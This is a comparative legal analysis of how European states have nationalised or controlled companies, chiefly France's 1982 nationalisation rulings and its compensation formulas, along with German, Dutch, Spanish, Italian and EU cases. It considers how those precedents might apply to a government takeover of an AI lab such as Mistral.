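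In March 2026 the AI minister said that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). Parliament did act quickly on Northern Rock and the steel Act of 2025. In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act to secure a British data centre, and any weights stored there, for 30 days while Parliament debated a takeover. Without an emergency, they would have to leave the lab with its owner until Parliament passed a new Act.

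## France: the 1982 constitutional ruling on compensation

On 16 January 1982 the Constitutional Council blocked the largest French nationalisation programme since the 1940s. It accepted that the state could take the companies but rejected the price the government had set.

### The bill of 1981

François Mitterrand, a Socialist, won the presidency in May 1981 after promising to nationalise major industrial groups and the banks. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de nationalisation* (1981), which the National Assembly sent to the upper house in October, listed five industrial groups: CGE (electrical equipment), Saint-Gobain (glass), Pechiney-Ugine-Kuhlmann (aluminium), Rhône-Poulenc (chemicals) and Thomson-Brandt (electronics). The programme also covered 36 banks and two financial groups, Paribas and Suez. The state already controlled three of the biggest banks, and the bill let it take the remaining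 private shares in them.

The state would compulsorily acquire the companies' shares on 1 January 1982 and give former shareholders state-guaranteed bonds instead of cash. Each company would help to finance its own purchase by paying a yearly levy towards the interest on those bonds. The cabinet would choose an administrator to run each company until its new board met.

The law let public bodies keep shares they already held. Some senators objected that nationalisation meant sole ownership by the state, but the Constitutional Council found that the constitution did not require sole ownership. A law nationalising Mistral could therefore let Bpifrance keep its shares.

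The right controlled the Senate, which voted by 184 to 109 that the bill was unconstitutional. Dailly, Chérioux and Fourcade (1982), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale*, note that the Senate had not voted this way on any bill since the Fifth Republic began in 1958. The government then asked the Assembly for a final vote, and the Assembly overrode the Senate on 18 December. That evening 174 senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council, and 123 deputies did the same the next day. The deputies included Jacques Chirac, who as prime minister began selling the companies back to private investors in 1986.

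### Article 17 and the Preamble of 1946

Two constitutional texts seemed to conflict. Article 17 of the Declaration of 1789, the source of the rule on just and prior compensation, calls property "an inviolable and sacred right" and lets the state take it only when public necessity obviously requires this. The ninth paragraph of the Preamble to the 1946 constitution, which reads more like an instruction to nationalise, says that any business that has, or acquires, the character of a national public service or a de facto monopoly "must become the property of the community".

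The government and some lawyers considered Article 17 archaic, according to Dailly and colleagues. They had a reasonable historical argument, since the Preamble was written while France was nationalising coal, electricity and the largest banks, and its drafters can hardly have thought that a text from 1789 prevented this.

The Council based its answer on the two constitutional referendums of 1946. In May, French voters rejected a draft whose new declaration of rights departed from the 1789 principles on property. In October, they approved a second draft, whose Preamble reaffirmed the Declaration of 1789 and added to it. The 1958 constitution refers to both the Declaration and the Preamble. *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (Conseil constitutionnel, 1982) therefore gives property full constitutional rank and treats the Preamble as an addition to Article 17 of the Declaration, not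 an exception to it. The legal scholar Quiot later supported this reading, arguing that the drafters of 1946 were probably no more hostile to free enterprise than those of 1789.

On this view, a public service or monopoly may have to pass to the state, but its owners must still receive just compensation. The government relied on the economic crisis, saying it needed companies such as Saint-Gobain and Thomson-Brandt to promote growth and reduce unemployment. The Council accepted this as a public necessity and said it would reject Parliament's judgement only for a manifest error. The government therefore did not need the ninth paragraph, because it did not have to show that either company was a monopoly. A French government could probably meet the public necessity test for Mistral by citing national security or dependence on American AI.

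The Council suggested that there was a limit to nationalisation. It noted that nobody had shown that these transfers would restrict private property and the freedom to run a business enough to breach the Declaration. A law that nationalised most of the economy might therefore fail even if it paid full compensation, but a law that nationalised one AI lab would fall far short of that limit.

Parliament could also name the companies to be nationalised. The Council rejected the opposition's argument that this broke the principle of equality. It held that each named group had features of its own, so comparing it with other companies did not show unequal treatment. A French bill could therefore name Mistral without the delay that a hybrid bill risks in Britain.

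### Why the compensation formula failed

The Council began with the general standard that shareholders were entitled to compensation for their loss, valued on the day of the transfer and ignoring any effect the prospect of nationalisation had already had on the share price. The last condition mattered because investors had known for months that the left might win and nationalise these companies.

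For listed companies, the bill set the value of each share by a formula with three parts:

value = 50% × average share price + 25% × net assets per share + 25% × (10 × average yearly profit per share)

The bill used the average share price and average profit from 1978 to 1980, and took net assets from the company's accounts at the end of 1980. Some of the banks had no listed shares, so for them the bill dropped the share price and gave profit and net assets equal weight.

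The Council did not object to using a formula. Article 17 required the state to pay before or at the time of the taking, so the state had to value dozens of companies quickly, and the Council was willing to accept limited inaccuracy. But it found four faults that went beyond limited inaccuracy.

One problem was that the formula did not adjust for inflation. It used share prices from as far back as January 1978 to set a value for January 1982, while French prices were rising by more than 10 per cent a year.

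The long average also did not reflect whether a company's share price was rising or falling. If one company's shares had risen steadily from 60 to 140 francs and another's had fallen steadily from 140 to 60, the formula gave both a price of 100.

The most serious flaw in the bill's compensation formula was its treatment of subsidiaries. The formula used the parent company's own accounts instead of consolidated accounts, which combine the whole group. A parent's own accounts normally record a subsidiary at about what the parent paid for it and count its profits only when it pays them to the parent as dividends. Compensation could therefore differ greatly between two groups with identical factories if one owned them directly and the other through subsidiaries.

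Finally, shareholders would lose their dividends for 1981. They would own their shares until the end of that year, but companies pay a year's dividend after the year ends, and by then the state would be the shareholder. The bonds would pay interest for 1982, but this would not make up for the lost 1981 dividends.

In an imaginary example, a group owns much of its business through subsidiaries. Its share price averaged 100 francs between 1978 and 1980, or 130 francs after adjusting for inflation up to the transfer. The parent's own accounts show net assets of 120 francs and an average profit of 6 francs per share, while the consolidated accounts show 200 and 12 francs. The dividend for 1981 would have been 6 francs per share.

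| Francs per share | Weight | Figure in the bill | Amount it adds | Corrected figure | Amount it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share price | 50% | 100 | 50 | 130 | 65 |
| Net assets | 25% | 120 | 30 | 200 | 50 |
| Ten times average profit | 25% | 60 | 15 | 120 | 30 |
| Dividend for 1981 | in full | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **95** | | **151** |

The bill would pay this group's shareholders 37 per cent less than the corrected formula would. Of the 56-franc difference, 35 francs come from the subsidiaries, 15 from inflation and 6 from the dividend.

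CGE was a real example. Dailly and colleagues put its net assets at 412 francs a share in its own accounts and 1,053 francs in consolidated accounts with updated values. The bill valued a CGE share at 334 francs. Applying the bill's weights to consolidated figures and to share prices from early 1981 gave 586 francs. The senators had requested these numbers from the companies' managers, who had an interest in a high valuation, but the accounting difference was too large to dismiss on that ground.

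The government had more success with the requirement to pay in advance. The Council decided that the bonds were close enough to cash, since shareholders would receive them with effect from the day they lost their shares and could sell them at once on the stock exchange. The interest rate followed the yield on long-term government debt and changed every six months, which helped keep the bonds' market price near their face value. The state would repay the bonds over fifteen years, choosing by lot which to repay each year. The Council calculated that the average wait would be seven and a half years and did not think this excessive. A French government could therefore nationalise an expensive AI lab without paying the whole price from one year's budget.

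Members of Parliament could not improve these terms themselves, because Article 40 of the constitution forbids them to propose amendments that increase public spending. Some had proposed a guaranteed interest rate of at least 11 per cent, and others had proposed cash for certain shareholders, but the Council agreed that Article 40 ruled out both. In France, a shareholder who wants more money therefore has to persuade the government or win before the Council.

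Outside shareholders in the nationalised companies' subsidiaries received no compensation, although they would now share ownership with a state-owned company. The senators said these shareholders would lose money as share prices and dividends fell. The Council replied that the shareholders' legal rights were unchanged and that the loss was only a possibility.

### Foreign-owned banks, mutual banks and subsidiaries abroad

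The bill nationalised banks that held at least a billion francs in deposits from French residents. One of its exceptions was for banks whose majority owners lived or had their headquarters outside France. The Council upheld this exception, although it looked clearly unequal because these banks had the same legal status as the others. It held that Parliament could reasonably fear that nationalising them would cause international difficulties and so undermine the purpose of the law.

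Under that reasoning, a French government may exempt foreign owners but does not have to. The reasoning was also rather generous to the government, which did not have to name any country that had threatened to retaliate.

The Council struck down a similar exception for banks that belonged to mutual and cooperative societies. It found nothing in their legal status, their work or the likely difficulties of nationalising them that justified different treatment. The government added three such banks to its list, although the prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, told deputies that he found this "absurd". The opposition's challenge had therefore made the nationalisation larger. Dailly and colleagues argued that Mauroy could have based the exception on the banks' particular status and cooperative business. He instead promised a later law that would let cooperative bodies have the banks back.

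The third dispute concerned subsidiaries outside France. The bill let the new managers sell these, in whole or in part, where a foreign country's laws or practices made it necessary. The opposition said that France was trying to make its nationalisation take effect abroad. The Council disagreed, because the state was taking the shares of French companies, whose boards had authority over everything those companies owned. It regarded any refusal by a foreign court to recognise that authority as a practical obstacle, not a defect in the French law.

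The Council struck the power down for a different reason. Under Article 34 of the constitution, Parliament must set the rules for moving businesses from the public sector to the private sector, but the bill left that choice to managers without any controls. Ministers first proposed that the government authorise each sale by decree. The Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 26 janvier 1982* (1982) records that the Assembly's committee thought this lawful but preferred to delete the clauses and avoid another argument.

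Dailly and colleagues warned that the deletion left a nationalised company with no lawful way to give up control of a foreign subsidiary if it had to. Owners could also move a subsidiary out of the state's reach before the law passed, as Paribas did with its Swiss subsidiary.

### The second law and what it cost

According to the committee's rapporteur, the Council upheld 44 of the law's 51 articles. But it held that the articles on price were inseparable from the rest, because compensation had to come before nationalisation, so the president could not sign the law. The government presented a new bill within days and used Article 49.3 of the constitution to get it through the Assembly. That article allows a bill to pass without a vote unless deputies vote to remove the government.

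The new formula, set out in the Sénat's *Projet de loi de nationalisation* (1982), abandoned the company accounts:

value = 114% × (best monthly average share price + dividend for 1980)

Each company could use its own best month, the one with the highest average share price between October 1980 and March 1981. This period ended before the presidential election, so it largely excluded the effect of Mitterrand's victory. The 1980 dividend replaced the one shareholders would miss, and the extra 14 per cent covered inflation in 1981. Subsidiaries were no longer a problem because investors had presumably taken them into account when they bought the shares. If the imaginary group's best monthly average was 125 francs and its 1980 dividend was 5, its shareholders would receive 148 francs instead of 95.

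The effect on the real companies varied widely. These figures, in francs per share, come from Dailly and colleagues. The last column applies the first formula's weights to consolidated accounts and share prices from early 1981.

| Company | First law | Second law | Change | First formula, consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGE | 334 | 492 | +47% | 586 |
| Saint-Gobain | 156 | 175 | +12% | 187 |
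| PUK | 114 | 124 | +9% | 193 |
| Rhône-Poulenc | 136 | 121 | −11% | 152 |
| Thomson-Brandt | 251 | 307 | +22% | 435 |
| Suez | 344 | 423 | +23% | 561 |
| Paribas | 227 | 312 | +38% | 371 |

The senators estimated that the new formula raised compensation by about 25 per cent overall. The increase appears smaller for the biggest companies when calculated from the senators' own figures. Multiplying the value per share by the number of shares gives a total price for these seven of about 22.6 billion francs under the old formula and 26.8 billion under the new one, an increase of 19 per cent. For the five industrial groups alone, the increase is 13 per cent.

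Unlisted banks had no share price, so the second law appointed a commission of five to value them, including the governor of the Bank of France and senior members of the country's highest courts. The commission had to estimate what each bank's shares would have sold for at the end of 1981, based on the bank's assets and profits and how these compared with those of the listed banks. It then had to adjust the estimate for anything that happened before the transfer on 1 July 1982. In the meantime, a government commissioner attended each bank's board meetings and could veto decisions that might affect the bank's condition.

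Some shareholders challenged the commission's decisions in the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. In one case they contested a price of 254.95 francs per share for most of the shares in BIMP, a small private bank. The court did not rule until 1986. Mistral is also unlisted, so a similar commission would be more likely than a stock-market formula to set its owners' compensation.

The Constitutional Council upheld the second law on 11 February 1982, and it was signed the same day. The first ruling had delayed the government by less than four weeks.

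### Criticism from right and left

The right saw the price increases as proof that the first law had been an attempt at "spoliation", or plunder. Mauroy had called that law's terms financially fair and legally beyond dispute. But the second law doubled the valuation of one listed bank, Société marseillaise de crédit, which suggests that the first would have paid its owners about half of what they were due.

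Dailly and colleagues thought the second law still paid too little. They claimed its values were in every case well below what the first formula would have given with consolidated accounts. That is true of all seven companies in the table, but by their own figures several banks, including Société marseillaise, did better under the second law. Their complaint about Rhône-Poulenc was stronger. Chemical companies' shares were at a low point across Europe in the months that the new formula used, and the state offered Rhône-Poulenc's shareholders 121 francs a share when they had paid 139 francs for new shares as recently as 1979.

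Professional valuers had also produced much higher figures. Merrill Lynch, for example, valued CGE at 830 to 920 francs a share. Part of the gap may reflect the value of control, because a buyer of a whole company usually has to pay more per share than the market price. The second law provided no compensation for control. This is defensible because a small investor had no control to sell, but the state was acquiring control, and a private bidder would probably have had to pay for it.

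The political right's most serious legal criticism was that the Council applied too weak a test of necessity. Article 17 says that public necessity must "obviously" require the taking, but the Council asked only whether Parliament had made an obvious mistake, which comes close to reversing the burden of proof. Jean-Pierre Fourcade, one of the three senators, pointed out that after nine months the government had still not published an industrial policy for the companies it said it needed. The Council was still right to be cautious, because whether public ownership would reduce unemployment was an economic question on which voters had just expressed a view.

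The left objected to any involvement by the Council. During the Assembly's debates in October 1981, the Socialist deputy André Laignel told an opponent that he was legally wrong because he was politically in the minority. Politicians of the right or centre had appointed all nine of the Council's ordinary members, and Socialists resented their obstruction of a programme on which the left had won two elections. Mauroy accused the opposition of trying to delay the programme.

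This complaint is weaker because the Council saved no company from nationalisation, and its ruling on mutual banks added three to the list. It did make the state pay more, but its main reason was that compensation should not depend on how a group arranges its accounts, which had nothing to do with party politics. The left could more fairly complain that the second formula did little for workers who owned shares. Compensation for Crédit Lyonnais shares, many of them owned by employees, fell from 765 francs a share under the first law to 342 under the second.

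### EDF and ArcelorMittal

French governments have not attempted anything on this scale since. When the state took full ownership of the electricity company EDF in 2022 and 2023, it already owned about 84 per cent of the shares, so it made an ordinary takeover bid for the rest instead of using a nationalisation law. It offered €12 a share, or about €9.7 billion in all. French market rules allow a bidder that reaches 90 per cent to force the remaining shareholders to sell, which the state did on 8 June 2023. Parliament's main role was to approve the money in an amended budget.

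Many small shareholders were unhappy with the price, having paid €32 a share when the state floated EDF in 2005. They also blamed the government for the low market price, because in early 2022 ministers had made EDF sell more of its nuclear electricity to competitors at a cheap fixed rate. EDF said this cost it more than €8 billion. The Paris Court of Appeal rejected the shareholders' challenge in May 2023.

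Their complaint shows a limit of the 1982 standard, which excludes the effect of an expected nationalisation on the share price but does not mention other government decisions that make a company cheaper. The owners of an AI lab might have the same complaint if the government imposed costly rules on the lab and then bought it. The EDF method would not work on Mistral unless its investors wanted to sell, because the state has only a small stake.

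The recent attempt to nationalise the French business of the steelmaker ArcelorMittal did use a bill, but the government opposed it. ArcelorMittal France has about 40 sites, including large steelworks at Dunkirk and Fos-sur-Mer. La France insoumise, a left-wing party, proposed the bill, arguing that the company was refusing to invest in cleaner production and was moving work abroad. The Assembly passed it by 127 votes to 41 in November 2025, according to Kallanish's *French Parliament backs ArcelorMittal nationalisation in fiery midnight vote*, which put the cost of nationalisation at €3 billion. The Senate rejected it on 25 February 2026, according to the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à la nationalisation d'ArcelorMittal France* (2026).

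Communist deputies brought the bill back, and the Assembly passed it again on 11 June by 106 votes to 49. The left voted for it, the right and President Macron's supporters voted against, and the far-right Rassemblement National abstained (Bonnefous, 2026, *La nationalisation d'ArcelorMittal de nouveau votée par l'Assemblée*). Nicolas Sansu, the Communist deputy in charge of the bill, now put the cost at €3 billion to €4 billion, according to *ArcelorMittal* (2026) by the parliamentary television channel LCP. Socialist deputies have proposed a more limited measure, a temporary nationalisation of the insolvent pulp maker Fibre Excellence (LCP, *Fibre excellence*).

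The ArcelorMittal bill went back to the Senate in June without amendments and has not become law. SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal France nationalization bill advances to Senate* (2026) notes that it still needs the Senate's approval. The Assembly can override the Senate only if the government asks it to take the final vote, as Mauroy's government did in December 1981. A government that opposes a nationalisation has no reason to ask, so the Senate can keep blocking the bill.

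## Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy and the limits set by EU law

The French government needed a statute to nationalise companies in 1982, but governments elsewhere in Europe have sometimes acted by regulation, ministerial order or decree. In the European Union, a government that takes or buys a company must also comply with EU rules on investment and subsidies.

### Germany's last resort

Article 14 of Germany's Basic Law allows expropriation only for the public good. Compensation must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's, so it can be less than market value. The ordinary courts settle disputes about the amount.

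Article 15 lets a legislature transfer land, natural resources and "means of production" to public ownership, with compensation on the same principle. No German government had used it by September 2021, when Berlin held a referendum on taking over the flats of large landlords. The proposal won 59 per cent of the valid votes. A commission of experts concluded in 2023 that the city could lawfully take over the flats, and most of its members thought the city could pay less than market value. If a government tried to use Article 15 on an AI lab, the owner would probably argue that a lab is not a means of production. Lawyers already disagree about whether banks are. A data centre seems enough like a factory to qualify, but it is less clear whether model weights would.

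German ministers avoided expropriation even during the financial crisis. Hypo Real Estate, a Munich property lender, needed about €100 billion in loans and guarantees, most of it backed by the state, after its Irish subsidiary ran out of short-term funding in 2008. In April 2009 a new law allowed the government to expropriate shares in a financial company by regulation. This power was much narrower than the one Parliament had given the British Treasury for Northern Rock. The government had to begin any expropriation by the end of June, and could do so only if no milder measure would work. It also had to return the company to private ownership once it was stable.

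The 2009 law set compensation at market value, which for a listed company meant its recent average share price. This was generous to Hypo Real Estate's shareholders, because the bank's share price depended on public support, as Northern Rock's had, and German law did not require valuers to assume that the support had ended.

The government never used the power. It offered shareholders €1.39 a share and acquired about 47 per cent of the company. At a shareholders' meeting in June 2009, it used its votes to have the company issue new shares to the state alone, which raised the government's stake to 90 per cent. It then forced the remaining shareholders to sell for €1.30 a share, which it could do because Parliament had lowered the threshold for such a sale from 95 to 90 per cent for the state's rescue fund.

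After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany's parliament amended the Energy Security Act of 1975 to let ministers put a company that runs critical energy infrastructure into trusteeship. They can do this only if there is a concrete danger that the company will otherwise stop doing its job and that energy supplies will suffer. The trustee runs the company for up to six months, and ministers can renew the arrangement. The owner keeps its shares but cannot vote them. If trusteeship is not enough, the government can expropriate the company and pay compensation.

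In September 2022 ministers put two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft into trusteeship. The subsidiaries held just over half of the refinery at Schwedt, which supplies Berlin. Rosneft sued, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in March 2023, accepting that banks and suppliers were abandoning the business because of its owner. Gazprom lost its German subsidiary altogether in November 2022, when ministers reduced the subsidiary's capital to nil, which cancelled Gazprom's shares, and had it issue new shares to the state for about €226 million.

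The energy law does not cover AI companies. A similar law for them would have an advantage over immediate expropriation, because a trustee could keep a lab's models running and forbid anyone to send the weights abroad while parliament and the owner argued about the price. The trustee would control only the German company, though, and could do little about copies of the weights that a foreign parent already had.

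### SNS Reaal and the price of a failed bank

On 1 February 2013 the Dutch finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, used a law passed the year before to expropriate SNS Reaal, a bank and insurer that had lost heavily on property loans. He took the shares and the subordinated bonds, whose holders rank behind ordinary creditors in a bankruptcy, and offered no compensation for either.

The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld most of the expropriation within the month. Settling the compensation took another ten years. In 2021 the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, awarded about €805 million to the holders of subordinated debt and nothing to the shareholders. The Supreme Court left that decision in place in 2023.

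Dutch law required the court to ask what would have happened to SNS Reaal without the expropriation, and what a buyer would have paid knowing that. Dijsselbloem answered that the company would have gone bankrupt and the bonds would have been worthless. The court's experts also expected a bankruptcy, but concluded that the bondholders would have recovered something. Suppose a bank owes €90 million to ordinary creditors and €10 million to subordinated bondholders. The bondholders get nothing if the bank's assets are sold quickly for €85 million, but €7 million if they are sold slowly for €97 million. The shareholders get nothing in either case.

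Northern Rock's valuer had to assume that the bank had lost its public support, which in effect meant assuming a hurried sale. The Dutch approach is fairer to investors because it bases compensation on what would really have happened without nationalisation. It is also riskier for the state, which in this case learned the price eight years after taking the company. An AI lab would have a much wider range of plausible futures than a property lender.

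### Nexperia and the 1952 goods law

Nexperia is a chipmaker based in Nijmegen that British ministers had ordered to sell its Welsh factory. The Dutch state has never owned it, but in 2025 the government intervened to stop its Chinese owner moving technology out of Europe. A government might fear the same from the foreign owner of an AI lab. The Dutch company NXP sold Nexperia to Chinese investors in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in December 2019, according to a timeline for parliament by Vincent Karremans (2025), then minister of economic affairs.

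Karremans's ministry had been discussing security concerns with Nexperia since December 2023. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025), a set of MPs' questions with the minister's answers, dates the crisis to the second half of September 2025. The ministry then received specific information that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production, money and intellectual property to a business of his own outside the group. Karremans also said there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved.

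On 30 September he issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). As originally passed, the *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (Staatsblad, 1952) let a minister forbid the holder of any "goods" from altering them, moving them or changing how they were used without written permission. Goods included intangible things, and the minister could require compliance outside the Netherlands. The state had to compensate holders for losses an order caused. A minister could probably use wording this broad to forbid an AI lab from sending its weights abroad.

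The order let Karremans block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's chip supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production could continue. In his letter to parliament of 14 October, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans said that the order was limited to one year and that those affected could object.

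This was a bold use of a law about goods. In written questions published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2025), MPs asked what emergency Karremans had in mind, since the current Act covers orders necessary to keep goods available "in preparation for emergency situations". He argued that Europe would otherwise have lost production it needed in a future emergency. That fits the wording, but it could also justify an order against almost any important manufacturer that planned to leave Europe. Karremans told the MPs that the government was very unlikely to use the Act again.

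### What the court did, and what China did

The day after the order, several of Nexperia's own directors asked the Enterprise Chamber to investigate the company. That October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and moved all but one of the shares to an administrator. The court took much more from Wingtech than the minister had. In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal explains that this was not an expropriation, because Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its majority of the votes. The court also said the minister's order played no part in its decision.

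The two proceedings were legally separate but supported each other. The state joined the court case to explain its order, and Karremans later cited the court's measures as one reason he could suspend it. A government should not count on similar help from the court with an AI lab, because the Enterprise Chamber acts in the interests of the company and might not object to a profitable plan to move research abroad.

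On 4 October the Chinese government began to require export licences for products from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The company makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut them into chips, package them and test them. Some customers ran short of chips and had to stop production, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 19 November. In that letter Karremans insisted that the order was "expressly not a takeover", but the company's business was disrupted anyway.

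The American and Chinese governments announced on 1 November that exports would resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, citing the new export licences and his talks with Chinese officials. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. The order could last only a year, so it would have expired by the end of September 2026.

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It found that Nexperia's Chinese divisions had split from its European and Southeast Asian ones since October. A Chinese court then froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. In November Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese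 units, which it accused of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech denied this, according to the *Global Times*' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and Zhang to stop interfering in Nexperia's business and to respect the court-appointed officials, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). The *Global Times*' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at €300 million and quotes Wingtech's position that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court's appointees are now asking investors whether they would buy a minority or majority stake, Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026) reports. If this leads to a sale, Wingtech could lose Nexperia without any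 state nationalising it.

Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reported that Wingtech's chairwoman threatened in December 2025 to claim up to $8 billion from the Dutch state. She would have to show how much of the harm came from the seven-week veto rather than from the court, the Chinese export rules or Wingtech itself.

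Karremans can fairly say that the European factories are still in Europe, and he had to act on short notice. His officials had considered how others might react and designed the order not to affect exports, but the Chinese government did not have to accept that description of it. Similarly, if a European government intervened in an AI lab that used chips or cloud computing from the United States, the American government could reject that government's description of the intervention.

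The Dutch government has since widened its screening of company purchases to cover AI and five other fields from January 2027, according to *Netherlands expands investment screening to AI and biotech* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such screening would not have helped with Nexperia in September 2025, because Wingtech had owned the company for years and nobody was buying it.

### Spain: Rumasa by decree

On 23 February 1983 Spain's Socialist government, less than three months old, expropriated Rumasa, the country's biggest private conglomerate. José María Ruiz-Mateos had built it from a sherry business into a group with hundreds of companies and more than a dozen banks. The banks had lent large sums to the rest of the group, and ministers feared a collapse would spread.

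The cabinet acted by decree-law, a measure that takes effect at once but lapses unless the lower house approves it within 30 days. The decree gave the state immediate ownership of the shares and postponed compensation. The Spanish constitution allowed this because it requires compensation for expropriation but, unlike the French Declaration of 1789, does not require the state to pay it in advance.

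The constitution also allows decree-laws only in cases of extraordinary and urgent need, and they may not "affect" constitutional rights, which include property. Opposition deputies argued that taking a man's whole business affects his property. In December 1983 the Constitutional Court split six to six, and its president, Manuel García-Pelayo, used his casting vote to uphold the decree. The court held that a decree-law could not set general rules on the right to property or empty that right of its content, but could take particular assets with compensation.

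The dissenters had the more natural reading of "affect". But their reading would have prevented any Spanish government from expropriating a failing bank before a run on its deposits, however urgent the case, and this probably mattered to the majority.

Because the taking had the force of statute, the family could not challenge it directly in the ordinary courts. They had to ask those courts to refer the matter to the Constitutional Court, where the government's lawyer could make submissions but they could not. The Strasbourg court ruled in 1993 that this had denied them a fair hearing. Disputes over the group also led to litigation abroad, including an English case about its sherry trade marks.

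A Spanish cabinet could use the same method to take a lab in Madrid overnight, leaving the owner no time to remove the weights. The Constitutional Court would have to accept that there was an emergency, and a majority in the lower house would have to approve the measure within a month.

### Italy: a short list and a long veto

Article 43 of the Italian constitution lets parliament transfer businesses to the state, or to communities of workers or users, with compensation. The businesses must be of pre-eminent general interest and must involve essential public services, energy sources or a monopoly. Italy used this power in 1962 to nationalise electricity, creating the state company ENEL. The electricity companies lost their power stations and received compensation in instalments over ten years, while their shareholders kept their shares.

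An AI lab would not obviously fit Article 43. It is not an energy source, and it is hard to call any lab a monopoly when several compete. The government could argue that hospitals and public offices depend so heavily on a lab's model that it has become an essential public service. That might be true of a widely used model, but not of a small research company with promising ideas.

In practice Italian governments rely more on their "golden power". A 2012 law created it for strategic companies, and later rules extended it to AI. It allows ministers to block a purchase, veto certain company decisions or attach conditions. In June 2023 they used it on the tyre maker Pirelli, whose largest shareholder was the Chinese state company Sinochem. Pirelli makes tyres with sensors that collect data about vehicles and roads. Ministers limited Sinochem's influence over the company and its access to information,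 and allowed only the Italian shareholder Camfin to choose the chief executive. Sinochem kept its 37 per cent stake and received no compensation.

### Costa's electricity bill and the neutrality of EU law

The Italian electricity nationalisation led to one of the most important rulings in EU law. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer and a shareholder in one of the old electricity companies, refused to pay a small bill from ENEL and argued that the nationalisation broke the Treaty of Rome. In 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that the treaty overrides national statutes, including later ones, but it did not require Italy to return the power stations. The court, which sits in Luxembourg, interprets EU law and is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg.

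Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that the treaties do not prejudice national rules on property ownership. A member state can therefore own an AI lab or a whole industry, or leave them privately owned. But the EU Court of Justice has read the article narrowly. In *Essent* (2013), it accepted that the Netherlands could keep its energy networks in public hands, but it treated the ban on selling them to private investors as a restriction on the free movement of capital, which the Dutch government had to justify.

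EU rules on the free movement of capital protect investors from other member states and, to a lesser extent, from the rest of the world. Taking an investor's property can breach these rules. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, which had cancelled many people's rights to use farmland and had not properly compensated them. If France compulsorily purchased Mistral, it would have to justify the purchase under EU law as well as French law, because the Dutch company ASML is an investor in Mistral. France would have to show that the purchase served a legitimate public purpose and went no further than necessary, and it would have to pay compensation.

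National security is such a purpose, but a government has to show that a fundamental interest of society faces a serious threat. Hungary blocked the sale of a gravel quarry to a company with foreign owners, saying that it had to secure supplies for local builders. In 2023 the court ruled that this reason did not meet the test. A French minister would have a much better argument about a lab whose models the armed forces used. The argument would be weaker if the minister only wanted to keep the profits in France.

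These rules do not bind Britain, which left the EU in 2020. British ministers could therefore take DeepMind Technologies without satisfying the Luxembourg court.

### When a state can keep a special share

Under EU law, a special share can be harder to defend than outright ownership. From 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down a series of special shares because they discouraged investors from other member states. France's special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine meant that investors needed government approval to exceed certain shareholdings. The court accepted that securing oil supplies could justify controls, but ruled against France because the law did not specify when ministers would refuse approval.

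Belgium won its case on the same day. Its special shares in two gas companies let ministers object only to particular decisions about strategic assets, after the companies had made them and within strict time limits. Ministers had to give reasons that a court could review. If France wanted a special share in Mistral, it would do well to copy the Belgian model. It could list the decisions it may object to, such as transferring the model weights or moving the main research team abroad, and give itself a few weeks to object on stated security grounds. A cap on total foreign shareholding, like the original one at Rolls-Royce, would be very hard to justify against investors from other EU countries.

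In 2007 the court also struck down parts of Germany's Volkswagen law, which capped every shareholder's votes at 20 per cent and gave the federal government and Lower Saxony seats on the supervisory board. Both measures came from a special statute rather than ordinary company law. Bpifrance might therefore be safer negotiating any vetoes over Mistral with the other shareholders, as private investors often do, than asking parliament to impose them.

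EU law may also limit Italy's golden powers, which let ministers attach conditions to takeovers. In April 2025 ministers attached conditions to the bank UniCredit's bid for a domestic rival, Banco BPM, and UniCredit withdrew the bid in July. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened proceedings against Italy that November because it thought the powers let ministers interfere too freely in banking. Italy could not easily justify the conditions on national security grounds because both banks were Italian.

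### Buying or funding a lab under the state aid rules

State aid is public money that favours particular businesses, distorts competition and affects trade between member states. Article 107 of the treaty forbids it unless an exception applies. A government must normally notify the Commission and wait for approval before paying aid, although some smaller measures, including research grants, are exempt.

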